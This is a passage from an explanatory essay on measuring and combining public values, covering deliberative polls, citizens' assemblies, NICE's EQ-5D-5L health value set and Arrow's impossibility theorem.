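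### When the total disagrees with intuition

In *Eliciting Public Values for Complex Policy Decisions*, Keeney, von Winterfeldt and Eppel tried the method on West German energy policy. They held two forums in which selected members of the public supplied the values and experts supplied the facts. The calculated results conflicted substantially with participants' intuitive judgements. Participants were eager to resolve the conflicts and did so during the forums, moving towards more moderate policies.

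Participants who came round to the calculated total may have noticed considerations they had neglected, or trusted the arithmetic more than their own judgment. Researchers could test this by adapting a method from the choice blindness experiments and showing some participants a total calculated from someone else's weights. If those participants accept it just as readily, they are deferring to the number. Keeney and colleagues thought the forums too slow and expensive for large samples, and suggested using them mainly with opinion leaders and representatives of interested groups.

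### Building a price for a damaged lake

Gregory and colleagues wanted to use decision analysis to put a price on damage to nature. They argued that researchers should act as architects, who build a value with the respondent, rather than archaeologists, who try to uncover one. They thought people have strong feelings about nature but don't hold them in the form of money. In a 1979 study by Slovic, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, people compared the harm that deaths from 34 causes do to society with a standard loss, which was $1 million for one group and $10,000 for another. Both groups gave almost the same multiples of their standard, such as 0.91 and 0.89 for a death from alcohol. The groups agreed on how serious the deaths were relative to one another, but their answers implied dollar values that differed a hundredfold.

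Suppose a factory has polluted Lake Michigan. The analyst meets three to ten small groups, such as environmental campaigners and local businesspeople, and works with them to list everything they value that the pollution has affected, down to measures like the number of dead fish per acre of beach. Scientists estimate the size of each effect, so nobody else has to understand the chemistry. The groups score and weight the effects, and the analyst adds them up and converts the total into dollars by using an effect with a known price. For example, if a fishery lost $50,000 worth of fish and that loss accounts for 2 of the 60 points of damage, the total damage is $1.5 million. The analyst then varies the scores and weights to see which disagreements between the groups matter most.

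This procedure avoids asking people to pay for damage that somebody else caused, a request that leads many respondents to refuse contingent valuation questions. Respondents also score 2,000 dead fish and 4,000 dead fish separately. Hardly anyone would give both the same score, but that may only show that people can see which number is larger.

The conversion into dollars is the weakest step. If the fishery's loss should have counted for 4 points instead of 2, the estimate falls by almost half, so Gregory and colleagues recommend making the conversion at several places. Fewer than 100 people would take part, and the analyst would choose them for their differing views rather than at random, so their answers could not represent the whole public's. Gregory and colleagues accepted that the procedure would influence people's values, as every method does, but it leaves a record of each step that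 outsiders can inspect.

### What a structured interview can miss

Some values are hard to express in a calm sequence of questions. Satterfield's *In Search of Value Literacy* (2001) argues that people may avoid saying that a forest is sacred because they fear sounding "flakey". She gave 48 people a story about a rare pine whose bark could treat cancer, and asked them how they would settle the dispute over logging it and why their solution was fair. She found that such stories helped people express a wider range of moral values, as long as the stories were not too emotional or controversial. She recruited her participants through an advertisement in a student newspaper, so other people may respond differently. She proposed combining stories with structured methods, and an interviewer could begin with a story and then ask for weights.

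Ordinary public consultations usually let people state their concerns without asking what they would give up to address them. In *Incorporating Value Trade-offs into Community-Based Environmental Risk Decisions*, Gregory (2002) says this leaves officials with long lists of issues that give them little guidance. He explains that organizers avoid asking about trade-offs partly because the questions are hard to answer and partly because some people find it offensive to weigh, say, children's health against money. He recommends raising the difficulty openly and getting people's permission before asking them to make the comparison.

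### How a deliberative poll works

Most citizens have little reason to study a policy closely, because one opinion among millions has hardly any effect. The political scientist James Fishkin invented the deliberative poll to find out what people would think of a policy if they had the time and a reason to study it. Organizers give a questionnaire to a random sample of the population, as in an ordinary poll, and then invite the respondents to spend a weekend together. An advisory committee whose members hold differing views checks the participants' briefing for accuracy and balance.

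At the event, the organizers divide participants at random into small groups, each with a moderator. The groups discuss the arguments for and against each proposal and agree on questions to put to a panel of experts who disagree with one another. Nobody votes in public or tries to reach a consensus. At the end, participants confidentially fill in the original questionnaire again. Where possible, a control group that did not attend answers it at about the same times, to show how opinions would have changed without the event.

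### America in One Room

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) reports on a poll that brought 526 American voters to Dallas for a long weekend in September 2019. Another 844 formed the control group. Participants rated 47 proposals on immigration, the economy, health care, the environment and foreign policy from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favour). The table gives the average ratings for six of these proposals.

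| Proposal | Democrats before | Democrats after | Republicans before | Republicans after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make undocumented immigrants go home before applying to return | 3.3 | 2.4 | 7.9 | 5.3 |
| Rejoin a Pacific trade agreement | 7.2 | 8.6 | 4.2 | 6.2 |
| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.9 | 1.8 | 7.5 | 5.7 |
| Raise the minimum wage to $15 an hour | 8.3 | 6.3 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| Give every newborn a savings bond | 6.8 | 3.5 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
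| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.1 | 7.9 | 3.5 | 3.0 |

The researchers classed 26 of the proposals as extremely polarized, because most Democrats and most Republicans took opposite sides and at least 15 per cent of each party chose the extreme rating on its side. The parties moved closer together on 22 of these, and on 20 the change was significant compared with the control group, whose opinions hardly changed. Sometimes the gap narrowed even though both parties moved in the same direction. Support for the savings bond, for example, fell in both parties but fell more among Democrats.

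People who had started at 0 or 10 moved towards the middle on all 26 proposals. Some of this would have happened anyway, because they could move in no other direction, but the change was again significant compared with that of control group members who had started at the extremes. Participants also felt warmer towards the other party. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' rating of Republicans rose from 19 to 33 and Republicans' rating of Democrats rose from 20 to 35.

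### Ten months later

Most of these changes faded. In *Can Deliberation Have Lasting Effects?*, Fishkin, Bolotnyy and colleagues (2024) averaged each person's answers on the polarized proposals into a score from 0 (most liberal) to 10 (most conservative). On immigration, participants' average fell from 4.34 to 3.17 over the weekend but had risen back to 4.01 by July 2020. On the economy, it rose from 4.26 to 4.79 and then fell back to 4.34. Compared with the control group, participants seemed to show no lasting change in opinion. Their warmth towards the other party faded similarly.

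Just before the presidential election in November 2020, however, 59.5 per cent of participants intended to vote for Joe Biden, compared with 44.6 per cent of the control group. Fishkin and colleagues attribute this to greater political engagement, since participants also followed the campaign more closely and were more confident in their opinions. Participants had been slightly more liberal from the start. The researchers tried to allow for this by predicting people's votes from their earlier opinions, and participants with middling scores still favoured Biden more than predicted. But people willing to spend a weekend discussing politics may differ from others in ways the researchers didn't measure.

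### Citizens' assemblies

A citizens' assembly meets for longer than a deliberative poll and ends with a recommendation. Ireland's is the best-known one to have influenced policy. Over five weekends from November 2016, 99 citizens, chaired by a judge, considered the country's near-total constitutional ban on abortion. Sixty-four per cent of the members who voted wanted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason, most of them only up to a certain stage of pregnancy. A parliamentary committee then recommended removing the ban, and in May 2018 66.4 per cent of voters agreed. The similar percentages are weak evidence that the assembly represented the public, because the referendum was only on removing the ban.

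Other assemblies have had less success. In 2004 an assembly of about 160 members in British Columbia recommended a new voting system. Almost 58 per cent of voters supported it in a referendum, but the government had required 60 per cent. In France, 184 citizens discussed end-of-life care between December 2022 and April 2023, and about three quarters of those who voted favoured some form of assisted dying. The lower house of parliament first passed a bill to allow it in May 2025, by 305 votes to 199.

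These cases are evidence that politicians take assemblies seriously. They are weaker evidence of what citizens value, because an assembly usually has no control group, and members working towards a joint recommendation have reasons to compromise.

### Does deliberation change values?

America in One Room asked about policies, so it can't show directly whether anyone's values changed. Democrats worried about the national debt and about imposing one minimum wage on places with very different conditions. They may have cared about low-paid workers as much as before but learned something about the policies' consequences. Republicans' views on immigration may have changed because some gave more weight to compassion after hearing about the undocumented relatives and acquaintances that many participants had. A values questionnaire before and after the event would help to distinguish changes in values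 from changes in beliefs about consequences.

Fishkin and colleagues cite earlier polls in which people who received only the information hardly changed their opinions. They take this as a reason to include discussion, but it also means that new facts alone don't explain the changes. Participants may have understood the facts better by arguing about them, or the people they talked to may have influenced them.

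Defenders of deliberative polls want to know what the public would think under good conditions, not what it already thinks. Fishkin and colleagues argue that, for this purpose, it doesn't matter much if participants later change back. That is a fair reply if participants changed back because they forgot what they had learned, but it is less convincing if they did so because the influence of a friendly group wore off. Organizers could test which explanation is right by sending participants the briefing again a year later, to read alone, and seeing whether their opinions return to where they were at the end of the weekend.

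### Moderators and group pressure

A moderator can influence a group by choosing who speaks or which argument to take up. The organizers in Dallas trained moderators to give no hint of their own views, and over 90 per cent of participants strongly disagreed that theirs had tried to influence the group. This suggests that open bias was rare, but people often fail to notice what influences them, as the shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's study did. Since the organizers form groups at random, they can also check whether the views of groups with different moderators end up further apart than chance would explain.

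The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has argued that discussion tends to push groups towards extremes, because members hear more arguments for the side most of them already favour and adjust their views to match those of other members. Deliberative polls try to prevent this with balanced briefings and confidential answers. In a 2022 study, Robert Luskin and colleagues, including Fishkin, examined about 2,600 group-issue combinations from 21 deliberative polls and found little sign that members became more alike or more extreme, or moved towards the views of the more privileged. Finnish researchers found in 2015 that even groups whose members agreed about immigration did not become more extreme when they had a facilitator and rules for discussion.

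Participants may still answer in ways they think will please the organizers, who will read the questionnaires even though other participants will not. This could explain some of the sudden warmth towards the other party.

### Who agrees to come

A random sample stops being random when people can decline the invitation. In Dallas, the share of people with no education beyond high school was 11 percentage points lower among participants than in the control group. Participants were also less likely to be white, married or homeowners, and their average score was about a third of a point more liberal. Fishkin and colleagues reply that the two groups did equally well on five of seven questions about politics and had similar opinions of people who disagreed with them. Comparing changes in opinion also removes any difference between the groups that stays constant, but it doesn't help if the people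 who came were readier to change their minds.

Organizers can reduce the problem by paying people and arranging childcare, and should publish how many refused. They also need to check the recruiters. In 2018 Ireland's assembly discovered that a recruiter for its polling company had filled seven places through personal contacts. All seven had joined after the assembly finished its work on abortion.

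Much of the evidence for deliberative polls comes from the people who run them. Democracy Journal says the method was "invented, and more or less owned and operated, by" Fishkin. The results would be more credible if another organization wrote its own briefing, trained its own moderators and asked a new sample the same questions, much as a second organization repeated the Exxon Valdez survey.

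## How Britain measures the value of health

The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which advises on what the health service in England should fund, uses Britain's official measure of the value of health to compare treatments as different as a pain drug and a cancer treatment. Unlike most deliberative polls, the measure has been checked by outside reviewers, who found so many faults in one version that researchers had to start again.

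### Patients describe their health and the public values it

Patients in clinical trials often fill in EQ-5D, a short questionnaire about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression. The current version offers five answers to each question, from no problems (1) to extreme problems (5). The woman with back pain might report slight trouble walking, no trouble washing and dressing, moderate trouble with her usual activities, severe pain and slight anxiety. Researchers write her state as 21342. Five answers to five questions give 3,125 possible states. An older version with three answers to each question has 243.

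Her answers describe her health but don't show how bad it is to live that way. To measure that, NICE uses a value set, a table that gives every health state a utility, with 1 for full health and 0 for being dead. According to NICE's *EQ-5D-5L value set modular update* (2026), these utilities should be based on choices made by a representative sample of the British public. Other people, many of them healthy, therefore determine the value of a patient's health state.

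### Trading years of life

The choices come from an interview method called the time trade-off. The interviewer asks a person to compare living for 10 years in state 21342 and then dying with living a shorter life in full health. She varies the number of healthy years until the person finds the two lives equally good. If 10 years in the state are as good as 7 healthy years, the state's value is 7 ÷ 10 = 0.7.

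He may think some states are worse than being dead, and then he would rather die at once than spend 10 years in them. For these states the interviewer puts 10 healthy years before the 10 bad ones. Suppose he finds this 20-year life only as good as 6 healthy years. If v is the value of the state, then

10 × 1 + 10 × v = 6, so v = −0.4

The lowest possible value is −1, for a state so bad that the respondent would give up all 10 healthy years to avoid it. *The EQ-5D-5L value set for England* (Hernandez Alava, Pudney and Wailoo, 2020) describes a version in which the interviewer moves in steps of half a year, so values rise in steps of 0.05.

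The method treats every year of life as equally valuable, but many people don't. A mother who wants to see her children grow up may refuse to give up even one year to avoid severe pain, and the interviewer will record a value of 1. Someone who cares little about the distant future will easily give up the last few years, which makes the health state seem worse than he thinks it is. The value therefore partly reflects how people feel about living longer.

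### From a few states to 3,125

Each respondent values only about ten states, and a whole study covers about a hundred. Researchers fill in the rest of the table with a statistical model. In its simplest form, each problem takes a fixed amount off the value of full health:

value = 1 − deductions for mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety

"No problems" carries no deduction, so the researchers have to estimate four deductions for each of the five questions, or 20 in all. In *The EQ-5D-5L Value Set for England*, van Hout, Mulhern and colleagues (2020) report values they had published in 2018. The deductions for slight problems are 0.058 for mobility, 0.050 for self-care, 0.050 for usual activities, 0.063 for pain and 0.078 for anxiety. These add up to 0.299, so someone with slight problems in all five areas has a value of about 0.70, even if no respondent considered that combination.

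This works only if the deduction for two problems together equals the sum of the deductions for each. Suppose the questionnaire asked only whether people had pain and whether they had anxiety, and respondents valued pain alone at 0.8 and anxiety alone at 0.7. The model would give the combination a value of 0.5. People might have said 0.6 if they thought a second problem matters less to somebody who is already ill, but researchers who never asked about both would not find out. The economist Denzil Fiebig makes this point with a similar example in *Expert evaluation of EQ-5D-5L* (2019), and cites Australian studies in which the first problem at the worst level lowered the value a lot and further ones lowered it much less.

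### Quality-adjusted life years

A quality-adjusted life year, or QALY, is one year in full health or its equivalent. Analysts calculate QALYs by multiplying the time a patient spends in each health state by the value of that state. Suppose the pain drug costs £6,000 a year and raises the value of a patient's health state from 0.50 to 0.80. It adds 0.30 QALYs a year, at a cost of £6,000 ÷ 0.30 = £20,000 per QALY. NICE compares such figures with a threshold, which for many years was £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In April 2026, NICE (2026) announced a range of £25,000 to £35,000, which the government had chosen.

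The official can now compare her two treatments. The drug's 1,000 pain-free years add 1,000 × 0.30 = 300 QALYs. The cancer treatment costs the same, and its 50 extra years add 50 × 0.60 = 30 QALYs if the patients' health in that time has a value of 0.60. NICE multiplies QALYs by up to 1.7 for severe conditions, but that would only raise the 30 to 51. On these invented values, an extra year of life is worth two pain-free years. It would have to be worth more than 20 for the cancer treatment to be the better buy.

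### The value set of 2018 and its reviewers

Until 2026 NICE used values from 1993 interviews with 3,395 people, who valued health states from the three-answer questionnaire. EuroQol, the foundation that develops EQ-5D, introduced the five-answer version in 2009. Van Hout and colleagues produced their value set for it from interviews with 996 people in England. Each person valued ten states by the time trade-off and chose one state from each of seven pairs.

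The new table would have made drugs that improve life without lengthening it seem much worse value. In one case study, the estimated health gain fell by 87 per cent. Because hundreds of decisions might depend on the table, the Department of Health and Social Care paid for an independent review. Van Hout and colleagues gave the reviewers their raw data and 82 files of code.

The reviewers, Hernandez Alava and colleagues, concluded that many respondents had not understood the task or had not tried. Over half said it was hard to decide when the two lives were equally good. Twenty-three gave the same answer for all ten states. Twenty-nine per cent valued at least one other state below 55555, the worst state on the questionnaire. In the final sample, 47 per cent valued more than a fifth of their states inconsistently, twice the share in the 1993 data. People who said they found the task hard gave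 fewer suspect answers than those who did not, perhaps because they were making an effort.

The reviewers also found that the statistical model was unidentified, meaning that different sets of numbers fitted the data equally well. The model assumed three groups of respondents who agreed on the relative size of the deductions but used the scale differently, so it multiplied the deductions by a separate factor for each group. A deduction of 0.1 with a factor of 2 predicts the same answer as a deduction of 0.2 with a factor of 1, so no amount of data could distinguish them. The estimation software draws possible values repeatedly, and the draws should eventually settle into a stable pattern, but they did not, even when the reviewers added the missing restriction and ran the software for 60,000 rounds. The reviewers judged the value set unfit for decisions about health care.

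### The authors' reply

Van Hout and colleagues replied that many of the suspect answers could be real preferences. The reviewers had counted it as inconsistent to give two states the same value when one was plainly better. But someone may think slight trouble walking is worse than full health and still not give up six months of life to avoid it. Someone who gives 44444 the lowest possible value, −1, cannot put 55555 any lower. When they left out such ties, Van Hout and colleagues found at least one inconsistency in the answers of 57 per cent of their respondents, compared with 75 per cent in the 1993 study. They added that nobody had reviewed the 1993 table in a similar way.

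That answers the criticism about ties well, but not the criticism about the 29 per cent who put another state below the worst one. The authors accepted that people make mistakes but argued that the mistakes cancel out, because the answers fell about equally above and below the model's predictions. This is weak evidence, since fitting a model nearly always leaves errors on both sides. Their argument about the unidentified model was stronger. If different combinations of deductions and factors predict the same values, the table can be right even though nobody can tell which combination is correct. Several other models had also given them similar results.

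The two sides also disagreed about mild states. The reviewers said the authors had treated 1 as if true values could lie above it, which would make mild states look too good. The authors published a comparison for the five mildest states and saw no bias in it, but the model's values (0.92 to 0.95) are all higher than the average answers (0.85 to 0.89). The authors thought the averages were too low because mistakes near the top of the scale can only lower an answer. They may be right, but the comparison can't show that the averages are too low.

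### An outside opinion

NICE asked Fiebig to assess the dispute. He thought the reviewers had mixed serious problems with minor ones and had not shown that any of them biased the table. He also compared the authors' complicated model with a simpler one that they had tried and rejected. The two models gave nearly the same value to moderate problems in all five areas (0.595 and 0.597), but differed more on the worst state (−0.284 and −0.235).

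Fiebig still advised NICE not to use the table. Health states have no true values to check the table against, so nobody could show that it was right either. He agreed with the reviewers about mild states and about several other choices in the model, and thought that too few states had been valued to test whether the deductions can be added together. He recommended new interviews, even if they produced the same table, because people needed to be able to trust it. He gave this advice although EuroQol, to which all the table's authors belonged, had funded his report.

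### Starting again

Rowen, Mukuria and colleagues (2026), in *A UK value set for the EQ-5D-5L*, interviewed 1,200 adults from all four nations of the United Kingdom, 92 per cent of them by video call. Together the respondents valued 102 health states. This time the researchers used only the time trade-off, and they chose among several statistical models by criteria they had set in advance. According to *A United Kingdom Value Set for the EQ-5D-5L* (2026), a summary from the society behind the journal, the interviews ran from January to September 2023 and independent experts checked the data at five points. The earlier reviewers had seen the data too late to retrain any interviewers.

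The checkers also reviewed the plan beforehand and confirmed they could reproduce the results. Other researchers can ask EuroQol for the data. But this is a small field. EuroQol funded the study and sat on its steering group, as did NICE. Koonal Shah, who co-authored the 2018 table, helped lead NICE's work on adopting the new one, and NICE relied on two of the 2018 table's critics to estimate its effects. Involving people from both sides makes a one-sided result less likely, but it doesn't make a mistake they all share less likely.

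According to Fiebig, the researchers who produced the 2018 table expected any new study to produce much the same values. But in the new interviews the worst state, which they had put at −0.285, came out at −0.567, close to the −0.594 of the 1993 table. The difference could be due to better interviewing, a different population or a real change in opinion, but the reviewers' doubts were reasonable. Like the 2018 table, though, the new one favours treatments that extend life, which was the point that mattered most to drug companies and patients.

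### What the new table changed

NICE held a public consultation in April and May 2026, and on 27 August it confirmed that it would adopt the new value set. It had planned to apply the change only to new evaluations and leave past recommendations alone unless other evidence changed.

Most states have higher values than before, and the lowest have risen most. The 1993 table took an extra 0.269 off the 211 states, out of 243, that included an extreme problem. The average value has risen from 0.137 to 0.322. Suppose the pain patient's value is now 0.66 without the drug and 0.85 with it. The drug adds 0.19 QALYs where it used to add 0.30, so its cost per QALY rises from £20,000 to about £31,600. The cancer patient's extra year rises from 0.60 to, say, 0.68 QALYs. The pain drug still gives the official far more QALYs, 190 against 34, but a drug with a smaller lead could fall behind.

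*Switching From EQ-5D-3L to EQ-5D-5L in England* (Biz, Hernández Alava and Wailoo, 2026) recalculated 39 past decisions. It converted the old values to new ones using answers from 50,000 people who had completed both versions of the questionnaire. The table gives the median changes.

| Type of drug | Decisions | QALYs gained | Cost per QALY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer | 17 | +13.7% | −12.0% |
| Other, extends life | 11 | +9.6% | −8.8% |
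| Other, does not extend life | 11 | −37.0% | +58.8% |

The 37 per cent fall in QALYs raises the cost per QALY by 59 per cent, because the same cost is divided by 0.63 times as many QALYs. This rise affects treatments for migraine, ulcerative colitis, sleep apnoea and psoriasis, among others. The new threshold offsets only part of it, since the government raised the lower end by 25 per cent and the upper end by 17 per cent.

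NICE warned that 11 decisions are too few to generalize from, and that most of these drugs add so few QALYs that a small price cut could restore their value for money. It did not expect patients to lose much access, but outsiders can't check this because it is based on confidential prices. NICE accepted that some disabled people, including those with multiple sclerosis, could lose out, and promised to train its committees to take this into account.

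Anxiety, depression and problems with usual activities now count for more than in the 1993 table. Mobility and self-care count for less, and pain still counts the most. NICE takes the differences as evidence that the public's priorities have changed. *Seven reflections on the UK EQ-5D-5L value set*, a commentary from the Office of Health Economics, a research organization, is more cautious because the questionnaire and the interview method changed too. For example, the worst answer on mobility used to be "confined to bed" and is now "unable to walk about", which sounds less serious. To find out how much people's priorities have changed, researchers would have to repeat the old interviews with the old questionnaire.

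### The industry's response

The Association of the British Pharmaceutical Industry did its own study of 71 past appraisals. Lamb (2026), in *NICE has updated how it values quality of life*, reports that its findings matched NICE's on which kinds of drug gain and which lose. The association concluded that patients could lose access to some medicines, or get them only under restrictions. It wants NICE to monitor the effects and take further measures if the new table keeps new medicines from patients.

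Drug companies have an interest in the outcome, but their request for monitoring is sensible because nobody yet knows how they will set prices under the new table. If the public does care more about longer life and less about relief than the old table implied, some patients should lose access to treatments they had before. Patients' continued access therefore won't necessarily show whether NICE's decisions match what people value, contrary to Lamb's claim.

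### What a checker can and cannot certify

Independent checkers can test whether the sample resembles the population, whether interviewers followed their instructions and whether the code produces the published table. These checks make the value set more credible and harder to distort, but they do not settle several choices that also affect the numbers.

Researchers have to decide which answers to leave out. In the 2018 study, they excluded 88 people and adjusted or reinterpreted answers from another 308. Rowen and colleagues let respondents point out valuations they would reconsider, and excluded those. This is better than having an analyst guess who made a mistake, and it resembles the advice to let people reconcile their own answers. But it leaves out the value the person would have settled on. If people mostly reconsider their valuations of the worst health states, the remaining answers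 could misrepresent those states. A checker can confirm that the researchers applied their rule consistently, and can recalculate the table with the excluded answers put back, but has no data to show which table is right.

Another choice is whether to ask the public or patients. The public pays for the health service and anyone may need it, while patients know what an illness is like. Patients who have adapted to an illness often give their own state a higher value than healthy people do. If people in severe pain valued their lives at 0.75 instead of 0.66, treating the pain would add fewer QALYs and keeping them alive would add more. The new table has already moved decisions in this direction, and asking patients would move them further. Patients who knew how NICE would use their answers would have a reason to exaggerate how bad their illness was.

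Most members of the public have to imagine the health states they are asked to value. They get a few lines about mobility, pain and so on, and a few minutes to picture living that way for ten years. People are poor at predicting what they would come to care about, and even a perfectly conducted interview can't give them the missing experience. The average in the table hides any disagreement between respondents who have lived with severe pain and those who haven't. If the two groups value the same state very differently, NICE could calculate a drug's cost per QALY with each group's values and see whether its decision changes.

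The interviewer also asks people about their own health, whereas NICE uses the answers to divide a budget among other people. OHE points to studies that asked people what the health service should do for dying patients, and many put better quality of life ahead of a longer life. The new table tends to put longer life first. Both findings may be accurate, since someone can want every extra month for themselves and still think a public service should relieve pain first. Researchers could ask the same people both questions, but NICE would still have to decide which answers to use.

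## Combining the values of many people

Once NICE has chosen whose answers to use, it must combine them. Suppose half of the respondents value a health state at 0.9 and the other half at 0.1. The average is 0.5, which no respondent gave. An official who says that the public values this state at 0.5 may mean only that the answers average 0.5, or she may also mean that the public has a view of its own, which the average measures. The second claim is hard to defend if another sensible way of combining the same answers gives a different result.

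### One project, two verdicts

Suppose ten households are considering a project that would cost each of them $50. Nine would pay at most $10 each for it, and one would pay up to $910. Together they would pay $1,000, a mean of $100 per household, for a project that costs $500, so it passes a cost-benefit test. But the median household would pay only $10, and the project would lose a vote nine to one.

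Economists who defend the test point out that the tenth household gains $860 after paying its share, while the other nine lose $40 each, or $360 altogether. The tenth could make up their losses and still be $500 better off. If it did, nobody would have a reason to vote against the project. But the test requires only that the winner could compensate the losers, and governments rarely arrange such compensation. The tenth household may also be so much richer than the others that it would miss $910 less than they would miss $10.

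Voting has the opposite fault, because it ignores how much people care. The project would still lose nine to one if it cost the nine households a penny each and saved the life of someone in the tenth.

### Majorities that go round in a circle

A health service can afford only one of the pain drug, the cancer treatment and a mental health clinic. The public consists of three groups of equal size.

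| Group | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Pain drug | Cancer treatment | Clinic |
| 2 | Cancer treatment | Clinic | Pain drug |
| 3 | Clinic | Pain drug | Cancer treatment |

Suppose a health service can fund only one of a drug, a cancer treatment and a clinic, and the public is divided into three equal groups. Groups 1 and 3 prefer the drug to the cancer treatment, groups 1 and 2 prefer the cancer treatment to the clinic, and groups 2 and 3 prefer the clinic to the drug. Whatever the service funds, two thirds of the public would prefer one of the other options. The Marquis de Condorcet described such cycles in majority preferences in 1785.

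Whoever sets the order of voting can then choose the winner, because the option left out of the first vote always wins. If people first vote between the drug and the cancer treatment, the drug wins and then loses to the clinic. If they start with the cancer treatment and the clinic, the cancer treatment wins and then loses to the drug.

### Arrow's theorem

In 1951 Kenneth Arrow, who would later help lead the American panel on contingent valuation, asked whether any other rule for combining rankings does better. He started from conditions that a good rule should meet. In the modern version, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) explains, there are five:

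- The rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- It always produces a ranking, perhaps with ties, and never a cycle.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, the combined ranking puts that option higher.
- Nobody is a dictator, whose preferences always prevail whatever the others want.
- The order of two options in the combined ranking depends only on how people rank those two. This condition is called independence of irrelevant alternatives.

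Arrow proved that no rule meets all five when there are more than two options. *From Condorcet's paradox to Arrow* (D'Antoni, 2024) gives an easy-to-follow proof for the case of three people, say Ann, Ben and Cara, whose rankings contain no ties. Independence means the rule can treat each pair of options separately. If all three people agree about a pair, the rule adopts their shared ranking. Otherwise one person disagrees with the other two, and the rule must determine whether that person's preference prevails over theirs.

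If a rule follows one person's preference against everyone else's on one pair of options, it must do so on every pair. Suppose only Ann prefers A to B, and the rule ranks A above B. If everyone prefers B to C, the rule also ranks B above C, so it must rank A above C. It must do this even if Ben and Cara both prefer C to A, so Ann's preference prevails on that pair too. Similar steps cover the remaining pairs.

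A rule therefore only has to specify which of the three people win when the other two disagree with them, so there are eight possible rules. If nobody wins alone, the rule is majority voting, and the rankings in the table above produce a cycle. If all three win alone, the minority always wins, and the same rankings produce a cycle in the other direction. Suppose two people win alone, say Ann and Ben. If Ann ranks the options C, A, B, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and Cara ranks them C, B, A, then Ann alone prefers A to B, Ben alone prefers B to C, and everyone prefers C to A. The rule therefore ranks A over B, B over C, and C over A, which is another cycle. In the three remaining rules, only one person wins alone. She also wins when one of the others agrees with her, because the third person is then alone and loses, so she is a dictator. D'Antoni extends the proof to any larger number of people.

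### What each escape gives up

Some rules work well if we give up the first condition and assume that people's rankings are similar enough. Suppose people are voting on how much to spend on pain clinics, and each person has an ideal amount and likes other amounts less the further they are from it in either direction. Duncan Black showed in 1948 that, with an odd number of voters, the median voter's ideal then beats every other amount. His result doesn't apply to the choice between the drug, the cancer treatment and the clinic. If the three could be put in an order like the spending amounts, the middle option would be nobody's last choice, but each of them is last for one group.

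Talking may bring people closer to such an agreement, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites a 2013 study by Christian List and colleagues with evidence that deliberation sometimes does. That would be a benefit of deliberative polls even if participants still disagreed about the answer. But they may agree on what the question is about partly because the organizers' briefing presented it that way.

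A second escape is to weaken the demand for a ranking, so that society may regard A and B as equally good, and B and C as equally good, while still preferring A to C. Allan Gibbard showed that this leaves only rules under which each member of some group has a veto. If everybody belongs to the group, society has no preference between any two options on which people disagree.

The Borda count violates independence. With four options, each voter's first choice gets four points, the second three, and so on. Suppose one voter ranks the options A, B, C, D and two voters rank them B, A, C, D. B beats A by 11 points to 10. If the first voter moves B to the bottom of his list, B drops to 9 and A wins, although every voter still ranks A and B in the same order. Voters can therefore gain by lying about their second choice. Gerry Mackie nonetheless thinks that independence is too strict a requirement.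 In the American presidential election of 2000, it would rule out using voters' opinions of Ralph Nader to compare Al Gore with George W. Bush, although Nader was on the ballot.

Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, say the most promising way to avoid Arrow's impossibility result is to use information that is richer than rankings and allows comparisons between people. For example, voters could grade each option as good, acceptable or bad, and the option with the highest median grade would win. This rule meets all five conditions once they are rewritten for grades, and Arrow acknowledged late in life that his theorem did not cover it. But Michael Morreau showed that if people may differ widely in what they call "good", their grades contain no more information than their rankings, and a similar impossibility returns. The same difficulty arises when comparing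 Danish and Bulgarian answers to a values questionnaire.

### Comparing the strength of people's preferences

Suppose funding the drug would raise Ann's utility by 0.6 and funding the cancer treatment would raise Ben's by 0.4. The drug then adds more total utility. But utilities inferred from one person's choices form at best an interval scale, so an analyst can double all of Ben's and they will represent his preferences equally well. His gain is then 0.8, and the cancer treatment adds more. Amartya Sen proved in 1970 that knowing the strength of each person's preferences does not avoid Arrow's result unless those strengths can also be compared between people.

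The British economist Lionel Robbins thought that no observation could justify comparing one person's happiness with another's. In *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1938, reprinted 1997), he recalled a story about a Brahmin who claimed to be ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with the Brahmin but did not see how anyone could prove him wrong scientifically. Robbins was willing to count people equally in practice, as long as economists admitted that this was an ethical assumption.

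People make rough comparisons between different people's needs with some confidence. A nurse with one dose of morphine gives it to the patient with a crushed leg rather than the one with a bruise, and she has evidence that the first patient is in more pain. But such evidence is much weaker when the differences are small, or when one person wants relief from pain and another wants more time to live.

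In the 1950s, John Harsanyi proposed an answer based on how someone would choose a policy if she had an equal chance of living each person's life. If she follows the standard theory of choice under risk, she will pick the policy with the highest average utility. To work this out, she must imagine living Ben's life with Ben's tastes rather than her own. Harsanyi believed that people who knew enough psychology would agree about such comparisons. In 1955 he also proved that if individuals and society all choose consistently under risk, and society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is, then society's utility must be a weighted sum of individuals' utilities. But the theorem does not determine the weights, so the official still doesn't know whether to count Ben's gain as 0.4 or 0.8. Critics such as John Rawls added that someone who might end up as anyone could reasonably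 protect the worst-off instead of gambling on the average.

Practical methods use weights that their designers chose rather than measured. NICE treats the distance between being dead and full health as equal for everybody, so a mother of young children who dreads dying counts the same as a man of 95 who is ready to die. Cost-benefit analysis counts every dollar equally, whoever pays it. Each method treats people equally in its own way, but the two lead to different decisions.

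Even a plain average can hide such a choice. Suppose the official asks 100 people how many pain-free years are worth as much as one extra year of life. Ninety say 2 and ten say 200. The mean is 21.8, which is above her threshold of 20, so she should fund the cancer treatment. If she had instead asked how many extra years of life are worth as much as one pain-free year, the same people would have said 0.5 and 0.005. The mean would then be 0.4505, making the drug's 1,000 pain-free years worth about 450 extra years of life, far more than the 50 that the cancer treatment provides. Using the first average means assuming that a pain-free year matters equally to everyone, while using the second means assuming that an extra year of life does. The median favours the drug whichever way she asks.

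### Consistent members, inconsistent group

Suppose an assembly is discussing assisted dying. Its members agree that the law should allow it if, and only if, dying people have a right to decide when they die and safeguards can protect them from pressure. They disagree about whether these two conditions hold.

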